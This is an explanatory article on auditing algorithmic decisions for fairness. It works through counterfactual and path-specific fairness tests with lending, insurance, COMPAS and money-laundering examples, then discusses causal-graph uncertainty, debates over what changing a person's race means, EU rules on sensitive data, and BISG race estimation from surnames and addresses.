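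"Counterfactual Fairness" first gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars will therefore overcharge people of that race. If a driver of that race had been of another race, she would be just as aggressive but less likely to own a red car, so her price would change and the insurer fails the test.

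The insurer can pass by using race as well as colour. Suppose the preference for red is X = αA + βU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, and accidents are Y = γU. The best linear prediction of accidents from X and A is

(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

The second term subtracts the part of the preference that comes from race, which leaves only aggressiveness. In this example, fairness through unawareness creates the unfairness, because the insurer cannot subtract the effect of race without knowing the driver's race.

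### One applicant and two tests

Suppose a lender works in a larger town with many districts, each with a deprivation score N. The protected attribute A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The equations are

N = 30 + 20A + U

credit score = 700 − 2N

U stands for everything else that affects where an applicant lives, such as savings or family ties. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 600. One applicant has A = 1 and lives in a district with N = 55, so she scores 590 and the lender refuses her.

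The counterfactual test has three steps. The auditor first infers her background factors from what is known about her. Since 55 = 30 + 20 + U, her U is 5. The auditor then changes A from 1 to 0 and keeps U at 5. Finally, the auditor recalculates everything that depends on A. Her district's deprivation becomes 35 and her score becomes 630. The lender would have approved her, so the model fails the test.

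The attribute-flip test changes the recorded attribute and holds all other inputs fixed. It needs no causal graph, so an auditor can run it on any system that accepts edited inputs, including a language model. Here, N stays at 55. The credit score does not use A, so it stays at 590 and the test shows no difference. Any model that follows fairness through unawareness will pass for the same reason.

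The lender can pass the counterfactual test by scoring people on U alone, for example with 620 − 2U. Since U = N − 30 − 20A, this equals 680 − 2N + 40A. Like the fair car insurer, the lender now uses the protected attribute openly, so the attribute-flip test detects a difference. The two tests give opposite results for both models.

| Credit score | Applicant's actual score | After the attribute flip | In the counterfactual |
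|---|---|---|---|
| 700 − 2N | 590 (refused) | 590 (refused) | 630 (approved) |
| 680 − 2N + 40A | 610 (approved) | 570 (refused) | 610 (approved) |

The attribute-flip test can also create unrealistic applicants. If U runs from −20 to 20, nobody with A = 0 lives in a district with N above 50, so the test scores our applicant as a kind of person who does not exist. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) makes this objection to flipping race while holding the ZIP code constant, and instead matches each applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances. Matching doesn't require a causal graph, but someone still has to choose which features the match must share.

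Income raises the same difficulty as the address. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, imagine a man with an income of 65,000 and a 60% chance of getting a loan. Gender affects people's job opportunities, so he would probably have a different income if he were a woman. They solve this by predicting only from features that the protected attribute does not affect. Our lender has no such feature. Kusner and colleagues expect that many real problems have few or none, so they try to recover the background factors instead.

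### Neighbours are not counterfactuals

If U is spread evenly between −20 and 20 in both groups, the score based on U also satisfies statistical parity. Kusner and colleagues show that this holds when the auditor can work out the background factors exactly and those factors have the same distribution in both groups.

Equal group averages do not make a model counterfactually fair. A lender could use 620 − 2U for the disadvantaged group and 620 + 2U for everyone else. Both groups would have the same spread of scores and the same approval rate, but a member of the disadvantaged group with U = 15 would score 590, and in the counterfactual she would score 650. The model would harm half the members of her group and favour the other half.

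Counterfactual fairness can also conflict with conditional statistical parity, which compares people from the same district. Two applicants might both live in districts with N = 45, one with A = 1 and U = −5, the other with A = 0 and U = 15. The score based on U gives them 630 and 590, so the lender approves the first and refuses the second, although their districts are equally deprived. Under counterfactual fairness, the two are not each other's counterfactuals, because different background factors led them to similar districts. The refused applicant may find that hard to accept, especially since the auditor inferred U and nobody observed it.

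Adding the protected attribute to a model does not always make the model pass the test. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a city predicts crime by neighbourhood from arrest records. Housing segregation makes location depend on race, and neighbourhoods with more police record more arrests. Location therefore affects arrests, whereas car colour had no effect on accidents. The most accurate prediction uses location even when race is an input, so it still changes when race is changed in the counterfactual. Our lender would face the same problem if living in a deprived district made people less able to repay.

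Passing the test then makes predictions less accurate. Kusner and colleagues measured this with records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They assumed that race and sex influence all three. The typical error was 0.873 with every feature and 0.894 without race and sex. It was 0.929 for a fair model based on an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, and 0.918 for a fair model that used only the parts of the grades and exam results that race and sex did not predict. The second fair model was more accurate but relied on stronger assumptions.

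### Accepting or rejecting the address

Under the original test, every effect of the protected attribute counts as unfair, whichever route it takes. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) lets the auditor distinguish between routes. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if a path of arrows leads to it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable. At Berkeley, the choice of department would be a resolving variable, so the effect of sex on admission through that choice would not count against the university.

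They use "proxy" for the opposite label, meaning a variable that the attribute influences and that should not affect the decision. This is narrower than a proxy feature as defined earlier, which only has to carry information about the attribute. They acknowledge that a proxy in their sense is initially just a descendant of the attribute that "we choose to label as a proxy".

Kilbertus and colleagues describe two views of variables that nobody has labelled as resolving or as proxies. The sceptic's view treats every path from the attribute as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, while the benevolent view accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. The score of 700 − 2N therefore passes if the district is labelled resolving and fails if it is labelled a proxy. If the district has no label, the score fails under the sceptic's view and passes under the benevolent view.

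An auditor who has labelled the district a proxy can also ask a simpler question, which is whether the decision would change if the same person lived elsewhere. This means changing the district directly and leaving race alone, and it is easier to imagine than changing someone's race. Kilbertus and colleagues say that a predictor R has no proxy discrimination if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

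for all values p and p′ of the proxy P. The "do" means that we set the proxy to that value ourselves, instead of picking out people who already have it.

Deleting the district may not be enough to meet this condition. Suppose each extra point of deprivation adds £500 to a resident's debts, and the lender takes 4 points off the credit score for every £1,000 of debt. With debt D in thousands of pounds, the score is 700 − 4D. Moving someone from a district with N = 35 to one with N = 55 adds £10,000 of debt and lowers her score by 40 points, even though the lender does not record the district. The score 700 − 4D + 2N removes the effect, but the lender needs to know the district and how much debt it causes. If race affects debt in other ways too, comparing debts across districts would give the wrong correction.

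### Following one path at a time

Path-specific fairness applies the counterfactual test only to the paths the auditor considers unfair. As *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines it, the auditor changes the attribute along those paths and leaves it unchanged along the others. If the auditor chooses every path, the test is the same as counterfactual fairness.

In *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) give the example of a loan decision, which race can affect directly, through income, or through ZIP code. They count the direct path as direct discrimination and the path through ZIP code as redlining. They treat the path through income as explainable, because a bank can reasonably refuse someone who earns too little.

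We can add income to our lender's model. Let income in thousands be I = 38 − 4A for someone with our applicant's background, and let the credit score be 632 − 2N + 2I. With N = 55 and I = 34, she again scores 590. The table shows her counterfactual score when the auditor holds the accepted features fixed and changes the others.

| District | Income | Counterfactual score | Would the decision change? |
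|---|---|---|---|
| Not accepted | Not accepted | 638 | Yes |
| Not accepted | Accepted | 630 | Yes |
| Accepted | Not accepted | 598 | No |
| Accepted | Accepted | 590 | No |

The applicant, the lender and the data are the same in every row, so the verdict on the decision depends only on how the auditor labels the district.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

For a whole population, auditors often divide a gap between groups into three effects. The direct effect is the change in the average outcome when the attribute changes but the mediators, the variables through which it influences the outcome, stay the same. The indirect effect is the change when only the mediators change. The spurious effect comes from common causes of the attribute and the outcome.

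The insurance example in the two-district town has no common causes, so it has only direct and indirect effects. If group membership affects where people live, the differences between group B and group A are as follows.

| | Direct effect | Indirect effect through district | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Prices by district (108 and 142) | 0 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Corrected prices (120 and 130) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

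If we accept the district as a resolving variable, both sets of prices pass, because the group affects them only through the district. But accepting the district outright would also excuse using it to guess people's groups, which is how the first set of prices was made.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proposes a stricter rule. The user decides which of the three effects fall under "business necessity". Those effects should be the same size in the predictions as in the true outcome, and the others should be zero in the predictions. If the district is a business necessity, an insurer could charge for the 6 that it really adds to group B's losses, but not 20.4, so the corrected prices pass and the original ones fail. If it is not, both fail and the insurer would have to charge everyone the same.

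An address can also be part of a spurious effect. So far, the arrow has run from the attribute to the district. Suppose instead that the history of a place influenced both which groups live there and how deprived it is. Changing our applicant's race in the model would then leave her district unchanged, so she would still have N = 55 and score 590, and the original test would detect no unfairness.

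*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a similar example from COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the graph the researchers built from the data and background knowledge, no path of arrows led from race to the score, so COMPAS passed Kusner and colleagues' test for race. Yet African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score, and the whole gap was spurious.

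Rho and colleagues argue that this should still count as unfair. They suggest that the hidden common cause could be the ZIP code. If the outcome were actual reoffending, one might accept a link through the ZIP code as an innocent correlation. But an algorithm could work out people's ZIP codes and use them to treat African-Americans worse. That COMPAS does so is a guess, because their data did not include ZIP codes. The result also depends on a graph in which race has no effect on defendants' criminal records, an assumption many people would dispute.

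### Who decides the label?

Data can help an auditor find features that might need a label. In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) test whether knowing the protected attribute makes each feature easier to predict. They sort features into those the attribute does not affect, mediators that policy permits and proxies that it forbids. The statistical test only produces candidates, so someone has to declare the policy that separates mediators from proxies, and their method then enforces it. Zhang and colleagues likewise start from a given list of "redlining attributes" that nobody can justify using.

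Data alone can't settle whether a variable is a mediator or a proxy, because both can have the same place in the causal graph. In Zhang and colleagues' example, income and ZIP code both lie between race and the loan, and they differ only in whether we think the bank has a good reason to use them. Even when everyone agrees on the labels, data on the inputs and outcomes may not be enough to tell whether there is unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two graphs, one with unresolved discrimination and one without, can produce identical data.

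The main argument for accepting a variable is that people chose it. For example, Kusner and colleagues accept applicants' choice of course at Berkeley if it was under their control. The argument is weaker for an address because, as Saxena and colleagues pointed out, many people have little choice about where they live.

A single label for the address may also be too crude. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes a case with two common causes, only one of which a decision-maker may use, so the total spurious effect does not show whether anything is wrong. An address has the same problem when it indicates both flood risk and race. One option is to correct the feature instead of accepting or rejecting it, as *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) does by removing the part that the protected attribute contributed through an unfair path and keeping the rest. For our applicant, this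 would replace her N of 55 with 35, which keeps her U of 5.

### A test on money-laundering alerts

Practical examples are rare. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a review of 414 articles from 2013 to 2024 that found none applying counterfactual fairness to real credit data, because the causal graph is so hard to specify. In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (July 2026), Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues apply it to a different banking problem, using simulated data to test models that flag suspicious transactions.

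The protected attribute was the sending account's country, which is a broad form of address. Regulators encourage banks to consider country, but it can also bring suspicion on innocent customers, such as foreign students with new accounts and transfers from abroad. The graph had two paths from country to a flag, one direct and one through the account's "transaction behaviour", a measure of the number and size of its payments. Multerer and colleagues regarded the direct path as unfair and the path through behaviour as potentially acceptable.

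The researchers used about 5 million invented transactions, of which 0.1% were labelled as laundering. Of the three models, XGBoost combined many decision trees, while GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA were neural networks that also used the pattern of payments between accounts. The researchers set each transaction's country to the United States, recalculated its behaviour and counted how often the model's decision changed. They then compared 21 other countries with the United States. An effect of 0.49 in the table means a model flags transactions 49% more often than it would if they came from the United States.

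| Model | Flip rate | Median total effect | Median direct effect | Median effect through behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15% | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| GNN-GIN | 0.21% | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| GNN-PNA | 0.14% | −0.06 | 0.09 | −0.15 |

Flags are rare, as DUO's home visits were. The study's accuracy figures imply that XGBoost flags only about 0.2% of transactions, so even a flip rate of 0.15% is large relative to that share.

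For XGBoost, practically all of the typical effect runs through behaviour. The model passes for most countries if behaviour is an acceptable reason for suspicion, and fails if it is not. There were exceptions, such as India, with a direct effect of 0.43. For GNN-GIN, the total can hide more than it reveals. France had a total effect of 0.29, made up of a direct effect of 1.71 and an effect of −1.41 through behaviour, which almost cancelled out. (The countries' names are only labels in the simulation, so none of this describes real French or Indian customers.)

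GNN-GIN also gained the most accuracy from the data on country and behaviour, which Multerer and colleagues see as an example of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Three models are weak evidence for such a trade-off, and the most accurate of them, GNN-PNA, had small effects of both kinds.

The choice of reference country also matters. XGBoost's effect through behaviour was between 0.45 and 0.63 for 18 of the 21 countries, probably because the reference was the United States, whose accounts were far more active in the simulation than any other country's. Comparing the other countries with France instead would probably have produced much smaller effects.

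Multerer and colleagues acknowledge that country probably influences other features besides behaviour. Their test of XGBoost left the bank and currency unchanged, even though they had inferred each account's country from the bank's name or, failing that, the currency the account used most. A German transaction moved to the United States would therefore still come from a German bank and might still be in euros. The test changed more than a simple attribute flip, but it still created customers who are unlikely to exist.

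## How far can a counterfactual verdict be trusted?

A counterfactual fairness test is only as reliable as the causal graph behind it, and the auditor has to assume at least part of that graph. This is a particular problem with socioeconomic status and address, because each affects the other. People with little money move to cheap districts, and growing up in a deprived district, with worse schools and fewer jobs nearby, can keep people poor.

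### Reversing one arrow

In the earlier credit-score example, an applicant from a disadvantaged group lived in a district with a deprivation score N of 55. The lender gave her 700 − 2N = 590 points and refused her, because it required 600. Suppose the group is people of low socioeconomic status, and low status adds 20 points to the deprivation score of the district where someone lives. If her status were not low, she would live in a district with N = 35 and score 630. The lender would then accept her, so the model fails the counterfactual test.

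Now suppose instead that living in a deprived district causes low status. Changing her status no longer changes her district, so N stays at 55, her score stays at 590 and the model passes, although the lender's formula and records are the same as before.

Data on status and district can't show whether status affects district or district affects status. If the two status groups are equally large, the reversed model can produce the same records as the original. This happens if nobody has low status in districts with N below 30, half the residents have low status where N is between 30 and 50, and everyone has low status where N is above 50.

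Both arrows probably exist, but at different times. The district where people grow up affects their status as adults, which affects where they live later. A causal graph cannot contain a loop, but it can include the childhood district and the current district as separate variables. The auditor then has to know how much of the 20-point difference is due to adult status. If k points are, the applicant's counterfactual score is 590 + 2k, so the lender's decision changes only if k is at least 5.

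An auditor who finds the reversed model's pass unacceptable could add the district to the list of protected attributes. Kusner and colleagues allow a fair model to use the causes of a protected attribute, and suggest that anyone who finds this odd should reconsider the list. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, adds that the test never requires changing the list, because choosing what to protect is a value judgement. If the auditor protects the district, any score that depends on N will fail. This is much the same choice as deciding whether to accept the address as a resolving variable, so the auditor still has to make it even with a causal graph.

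### Auditing over many graphs

Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different causal graphs, far too many to check by hand. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) suggests that auditors state only the restrictions they are sure of, such as that a criminal record cannot change someone's age, and then test the model under many graphs that fit both these restrictions and the data.

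The researchers draw repeated random samples from the data and run a causal discovery algorithm on each, which looks for graphs consistent with the statistical relationships among the variables. The data often don't settle which way an arrow points, so the researchers keep every version. For each graph, they fit equations, calculate everyone's counterfactual and count how many predictions change. The counts across all the graphs give a range instead of a single figure.

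The first test used 1,000 invented people, each with a two-valued protected attribute and two other features. The table shows how many of one model's negative predictions became positive when the attribute changed from 0 to 1.

| Auditor's assumption | Average share that changed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 0–67.8% |
| The attribute comes before both features | 59.5% | 50.3–71.2% |
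| The attribute does not directly affect the second feature | 18.7% | 0–64.4% |
| The attribute does not directly affect the first feature | 0.3% | 0–4.8% |

Every row uses the same data and model. With no assumptions, the auditor learns almost nothing. Knowing that the attribute comes first is enough to produce a clear failure, but forbidding a single arrow in the graph produces an equally clear pass. A narrow range therefore shows only that the graphs give similar results, which they will also do if the auditor has imposed the same mistake on all of them.

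Valério and colleagues also used court records of 6,150 defendants in Florida, the data behind the debate about COMPAS. They trained their own models to predict reoffending without using race. They assumed that race, age and sex do not affect one another and that nothing else in the data affects them. These assumptions left 352 graphs. When they changed the race of white defendants to African-American, 26.5% of the simplest model's low-risk predictions became high-risk, with a range of 24.5% to 29.1%. For another model, the figure was 42.2%.

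In contrast, Rho and colleagues found no path from race to the COMPAS score in the same court records, so the score passed their audit. The two audits tested different models, but their causal graphs also differ. A change of race could alter the predictions of Valério and colleagues' models only through the defendant's record or current charge, so race must affect at least one of these in their graphs, while in Rho and colleagues' graph it affects neither. A likely reason is that Valério and colleagues assume there are no hidden common causes. If nothing can cause race and nothing hidden can influence both race and criminal records, any association between the two must be an effect of race.

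The algorithm's confidence in a graph is a poor guide to whether the graph is right. In the Adult census data, the audit with no restrictions on the graph's arrows suggested no discrimination by sex, but with great uncertainty. Once the researchers ruled out arrows into age, race, sex and native country, the audit showed with high confidence that the models were unfair to women. But the algorithm's confidence in the graph fell, because the restrictions had removed arrows that made no sense but had high confidence.

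### Bounds instead of a single answer

Even the correct causal graph may not determine a counterfactual verdict. The lender in the two-district town approves 64% of group A and 46% of group B. Suppose we know that group membership affects the decision only through the district, and that there are no hidden common causes. We may still be unable to tell how many of the refused members of group B the lender would have approved if they had belonged to group A.

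The change could help anywhere from a third to all of the applicants the lender refused. If it would harm nobody, the 18-point rise in the approval rate, from 46% to 64%, means that it would help a third of the 54% who were refused. But the overall rate would also be 64% if the change helped all of the 54% and harmed most of the people the lender approved. The records are consistent with both possibilities because we see each person in only one group.

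Rho and colleagues therefore calculate bounds. They use a causal discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and discard graphs that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining graph, they sample thousands of combinations of hidden factors and equations that could have produced the data. They calculate the fairness measure for each combination and report the range that contains 95% of the results. They also prove that a limited number of values is enough to represent each hidden factor, whatever form it takes. With four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, for example, each hidden factor needs only 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values.

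In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. The results for COMPAS were less informative. The direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score was between −23.5 and +0.1 percentage points. The indirect effect of being male, through criminal record and charge, was between −5.8 and +17.4 points, so even its direction is unknown.

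The range for the spurious effect of race was much narrower, at 23.5 to 27.7 points. But this adds little to the raw data, because without a path from race to the score, the whole 25.4-point gap in high scores had to count as spurious.

The method can combine several graphs, but for COMPAS the researchers used only one for each protected attribute. Their ranges therefore include uncertainty about hidden factors but not about the graph, whereas those of Valério and colleagues do the reverse. An audit that included both kinds of uncertainty would probably produce wider ranges than either study.

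### What the Berkeley data can reject

Another approach is to ask which causal claims the data can rule out. Bhadane and colleagues did this for the Berkeley admissions data, allowing for a hidden factor that affects both where people apply and whether they get in. William Kruskal's original example of such a factor was the applicant's state of residence, which is part of an address.

Bhadane and colleagues applied the inequality described earlier to the six largest departments. They drew a million plausible versions of the true admission probabilities from the data, and every one satisfied the inequality. The data are therefore consistent with a model in which sex has no direct effect on admission, but also with models in which it does. This result does not clear the university, and Bhadane and colleagues call the question of fairness "undecidable" from these data.

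They also reproduce a formula for how large the direct effect could be. Applied to the town, it gives these limits for the effect of belonging to group B on approval in district d:

lowest = P(approved, d | B) + P(refused, d | A) − 1

highest = 1 − P(refused, d | B) − P(approved, d | A)

In North, the lender approves 70% of both groups. But if a hidden factor such as savings affects both where people live and whether they get a loan, belonging to group B could lower the chance of approval there by as much as 62 percentage points (0.14 + 0.24 − 1 = −0.62) or raise it by as much as 38 (1 − 0.06 − 0.56 = 0.38).

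Equal admission rates can mislead even without a hidden common cause. One of Bhadane and colleagues' examples amounts to an admissions office that tosses a coin for each applicant. On heads it admits women and rejects men, and on tails it does the opposite. Both sexes have a 50% admission rate in every department, yet each applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different.

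Access to the decision-maker's model removes part of the uncertainty in a counterfactual verdict. An auditor who can run the model on edited applications can observe the direct effect of an input instead of inferring it from past decisions. But the auditor cannot learn from running the model how race or status affected where the applicant lives.

### Does the test reduce to statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are basically equivalent. If they were, auditors could compare approval rates and would not need causal graphs.

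If people's background factors are independent of the protected attribute, a counterfactually fair model satisfies parity. The argument for this implication resembles the one in the previous section.

For the converse, they take any model that satisfies parity and treat its output as a background factor. They then choose a causal model in which changing someone's group leaves this factor, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. This makes the original model counterfactually fair by construction.

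They also compared methods on the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues had used. Two simple methods adjusted each group's predictions so that all groups had the same distribution. Their typical errors were 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the counterfactually fair model based on estimated knowledge. The counterfactually fair model based on the unexplained parts of grades and exam results had a lower error, 0.908, but failed the parity test.

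Rosenblatt and Witter prefer the simple methods partly because those methods preserve the order of people's predictions within each group. If one Black man has a higher unadjusted prediction than another, his adjusted prediction is also higher. The counterfactual methods often changed this order.

Silva, who helped to devise counterfactual fairness, replies that in general neither counterfactual fairness nor parity implies the other. A counterfactually fair model can fail parity if it uses something that is associated with the protected attribute but is not an effect of it. For example, when the arrow is reversed so that deprivation causes low status, the score of 700 − 2N is counterfactually fair, yet the lender approves everyone of higher status and only half the people of low status. Versions of the test that accept some causal paths have no simple connection with parity either.

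Silva's counterexample to the second direction, from parity to counterfactual fairness, is a model that scores people by their position within their own group. A lender might, for example, rank each applicant's district against those of other members of her group. Both groups then have the same distribution of scores, so the lender satisfies parity. But the score is counterfactually fair only if each applicant would have held the same position in the other group.

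Suppose she is one standard deviation above her group's average, which puts her ahead of about 84% of its members if positions follow a bell curve. If positions in the two groups were perfectly correlated, she would keep her position. If the correlation were 0.5, we would expect her to be only half a standard deviation above average in the other group, and she could easily be below average. We cannot learn the correlation from any data, because nobody is ever observed in both groups, and Silva points out that even an experiment would not help.

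The disagreement is partly about what each side is trying to prove. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model, and their proof relies on being free to choose one. Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. This objection is decisive for an audit, because the auditor wants to know what would have happened to a real applicant. A lender cannot establish that just by choosing a causal model under which its decisions are fair.

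Parity is still useful as a partial test. Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies parity at Berkeley, assuming no hidden factor influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables. Under that assumption, the gap between men's and women's overall admission rates shows that the university fails the original test, which also treats the effect of sex through department choice as unfair.

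The same reasoning applies to an address if it is purely a result of the protected attribute. If the address helps to cause low status, or shares a historical cause with race, a gap in approval rates does not prove a counterfactual failure. Equal approval rates do not prove a pass in any of these cases.

### Is "the same person with another race" a clear idea?

The difficulties so far concern what an auditor can know. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise the deeper objection that the counterfactual may not describe anything definite. Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that we can change one arrow without changing the other arrows or the meaning of any variable.

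Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call a relation constitutive, as opposed to causal, when one thing is part of what another thing is. Academic departments, for example, are part of a university and do not cause it. Mass and the papacy are likewise part of what Catholicism is. If a graph showed being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing that the Pope is infallible, we could delete the arrow to Mass, send all Catholics to synagogue on Saturdays, and wrongly treat Catholicism as otherwise unchanged.

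They argue that many supposed effects of sex and race are also part of what sex and race are, and that these explain why discrimination is a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, perhaps unkindly. The rejections would be discrimination of the familiar kind only if society treated such people differently in many areas of life, for example by steering them away from mathematics. A graph that separates sex from all these patterns leaves out the reason we worried about sex discrimination.

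If living in segregated neighbourhoods is part of what it means to be Black in the United States, an auditor who changes an applicant's race and adjusts her address cannot claim that she is the same person with one attribute changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mention asking what effect race would have if Black and white people had the same distribution of neighbourhoods, but they doubt that the answer would show whether a practice is discriminatory in a world where the distributions differ.

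*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) examines which theory of race the counterfactual test requires. Sceptics deny that race exists, so under their theory the test has nothing to change. Constructivists hold that history, power and social practices created racial categories, so race cannot be changed separately from them. The test fits most easily with the theory that race is a biological trait of the individual, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

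Kusner and colleagues reply that an auditor can change a single component of race, such as how other people perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is no agreed perception of race either, so the auditor still needs a theory of what people are perceiving. Silva thinks the general objection goes too far, because even if race consists of many things that nobody could change all at once, some meaningful aspect of it could still be a cause.

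Silva's point seems right for specific components, but the auditor has to say whose perception changes, and when. Changing the race that a loan officer perceives leaves our applicant's district at N = 55, so a score based only on the district stays at 590. Changing the race that landlords perceived when she was looking for a home could have put her in a different district. If their treatment of her accounts for at least 5 points of N, the lender would have approved her. Asking about either change is clearer than asking what would have happened if she had been white, but each covers only part of how race affects people's lives.

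The simpler test described earlier changes only the applicant's district, so an auditor can run it without a theory of race. The auditor still needs such a theory to explain why the district matters morally.

Kasirzadeh and Smart want auditors who use counterfactuals to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, what they hold fixed and why, and what they lose by turning race into a variable. They do not call for a ban on counterfactuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, and argue that people need such a diagram before they can debate which practices are fair. They accept that settling that debate also requires a moral theory.

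### Is socioeconomic status easier to change?

Counterfactual claims about socioeconomic status are in some ways easier to test than those about race. People gain and lose income, change jobs and finish degrees, so we can observe the same person at different levels of status. A cash grant allocated by lottery changes income without directly changing anything else, and no comparable experiment exists for race as a whole.

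But status also has several components, and the auditor must choose which to change. If our applicant had received a pay rise last month, she would probably still live in the same district, and her score would stay at 590. If her parents had been wealthy, she might have grown up and settled somewhere else. Both are changes in socioeconomic status, but they can produce opposite verdicts on the same model.

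The constitutive objection also remains. Kasirzadeh and Smart include class among the categories that constructivists trace to history and power. The objection applies literally when an auditor has no income data and measures status by the deprivation of the applicant's district. The auditor has then defined the recorded status by the district, so the district is neither a cause nor an effect of it. Changing the applicant's status means changing her district, and any model that reacts to deprivation will fail the audit.

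## What goes wrong when auditors guess race from names and addresses?

Most of the tests described so far require an auditor to know which group each person belongs to, but organisations often don't have this information. In the United States, credit rules forbid lenders to discriminate by race but also generally forbid them to ask applicants their race, except for mortgages, where lenders must collect and report it. This led auditors to estimate race from names and addresses, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) describe in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Even where asking is legal, many people do not answer, including most of the pymetrics applicants. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, note that some applicants hide their gender in fields dominated by the other gender because they fear discrimination.

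Auditors who lack data on race can estimate it from names and addresses, but the errors in these estimates are not random. If the estimate and the audited decision both depend on address, the auditor can mistake an effect of place for an effect of race, or miss an effect of race.

### What European law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing sensitive data, with narrow exceptions. Sensitive data include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health, but not sex, age or income. A bank that collected its customers' ethnicity to test a model for bias could therefore break the law.

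The EU's AI Act contains an exception for detecting and correcting bias, which legislators rewrote in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new Article 4a, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* reproduces, lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that score people for credit or screen job applicants, process sensitive data "to the extent strictly necessary" for this purpose. The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers must meet several conditions, including that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, records that the amendment also covers organisations that use AI systems and providers of other kinds of system.

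In a joint opinion in January 2026, reported by the National Law Review, European data protection authorities had recommended limits on this extension: keeping the test of strict necessity, a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendment "weakens or complicates safeguards".

*Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) argues that auditors who guess people's ethnicity instead of asking for it must still follow these rules. The GDPR covers opinions about a person as well as facts, so a guess about someone's ethnicity is sensitive data even if it is wrong. A surname or postcode can also become sensitive data when someone uses it to infer ethnicity. The paper discusses an earlier version of the exception, but Article 4a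 keeps the strict necessity test on which much of the argument depends.

Under that test, an auditor has to compare the available methods. Guessing uses more data about each person than asking does, is usually less accurate, and gives people no say in how the auditor classifies them. But a stored list of true ethnicities is easier to misuse than a list of surnames and addresses. Papageorgiou concludes that the best choice depends on the case. Group totals, like those Algorithm Audit obtained for DUO's students, raise fewer problems because it is debatable whether they are data about any individual.

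### How BISG works

BISG starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, which the US Census Bureau publishes for all but rare surnames. It then uses the person's address to update that share:

P(r|s,g) = P(r|s) P(g|r) / Σ P(r′|s) P(g|r′)

Here r is the group, s is the surname and g is the area. P(g|r) is the share of group r's members who live in area g, and the sum runs over all groups.

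Suppose 75% of the people in the two-district town with a certain surname belong to group B. For someone with that surname in South, the probability of belonging to group B is

0.75 × 0.8 / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 92%

For someone with the same surname in North, it is 43%. An auditor who assigns people to their most probable group would count a woman with this surname in group B while she lived in South and in group A after she moved to North.

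The formula assumes that surname and address are independent within each group. Relatives who share a surname and live near one another violate this assumption. A longer version called BIFSG also uses first names and makes the same assumption about them.

### The same approvals, two different gaps

To see how these errors affect an audit, suppose an auditor of the town's lender has only the applicants' addresses. The lender approves 70% of applicants in North and 40% in South, regardless of group, so the true gap in approval rates between the groups is 18 percentage points.

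The simplest method is to label everyone in South as group B and everyone in North as group A. The auditor then reports approval rates of 40% for group B and 70% for group A, a gap of 30 points. That gap is too large because the 100 members of group A in South count towards group B's low rate, and the 100 members of group B in North count towards group A's high rate.

Alternatively, the auditor can count each person partly in both groups. Each applicant in South counts as 0.8 of a member of group B and 0.2 of a member of group A, and the reverse holds in North. The approval rate for group B is then

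(0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 350) / 500 = 46%

The rate for group A is 64%, so the weighted gap is 18 points, which is correct.

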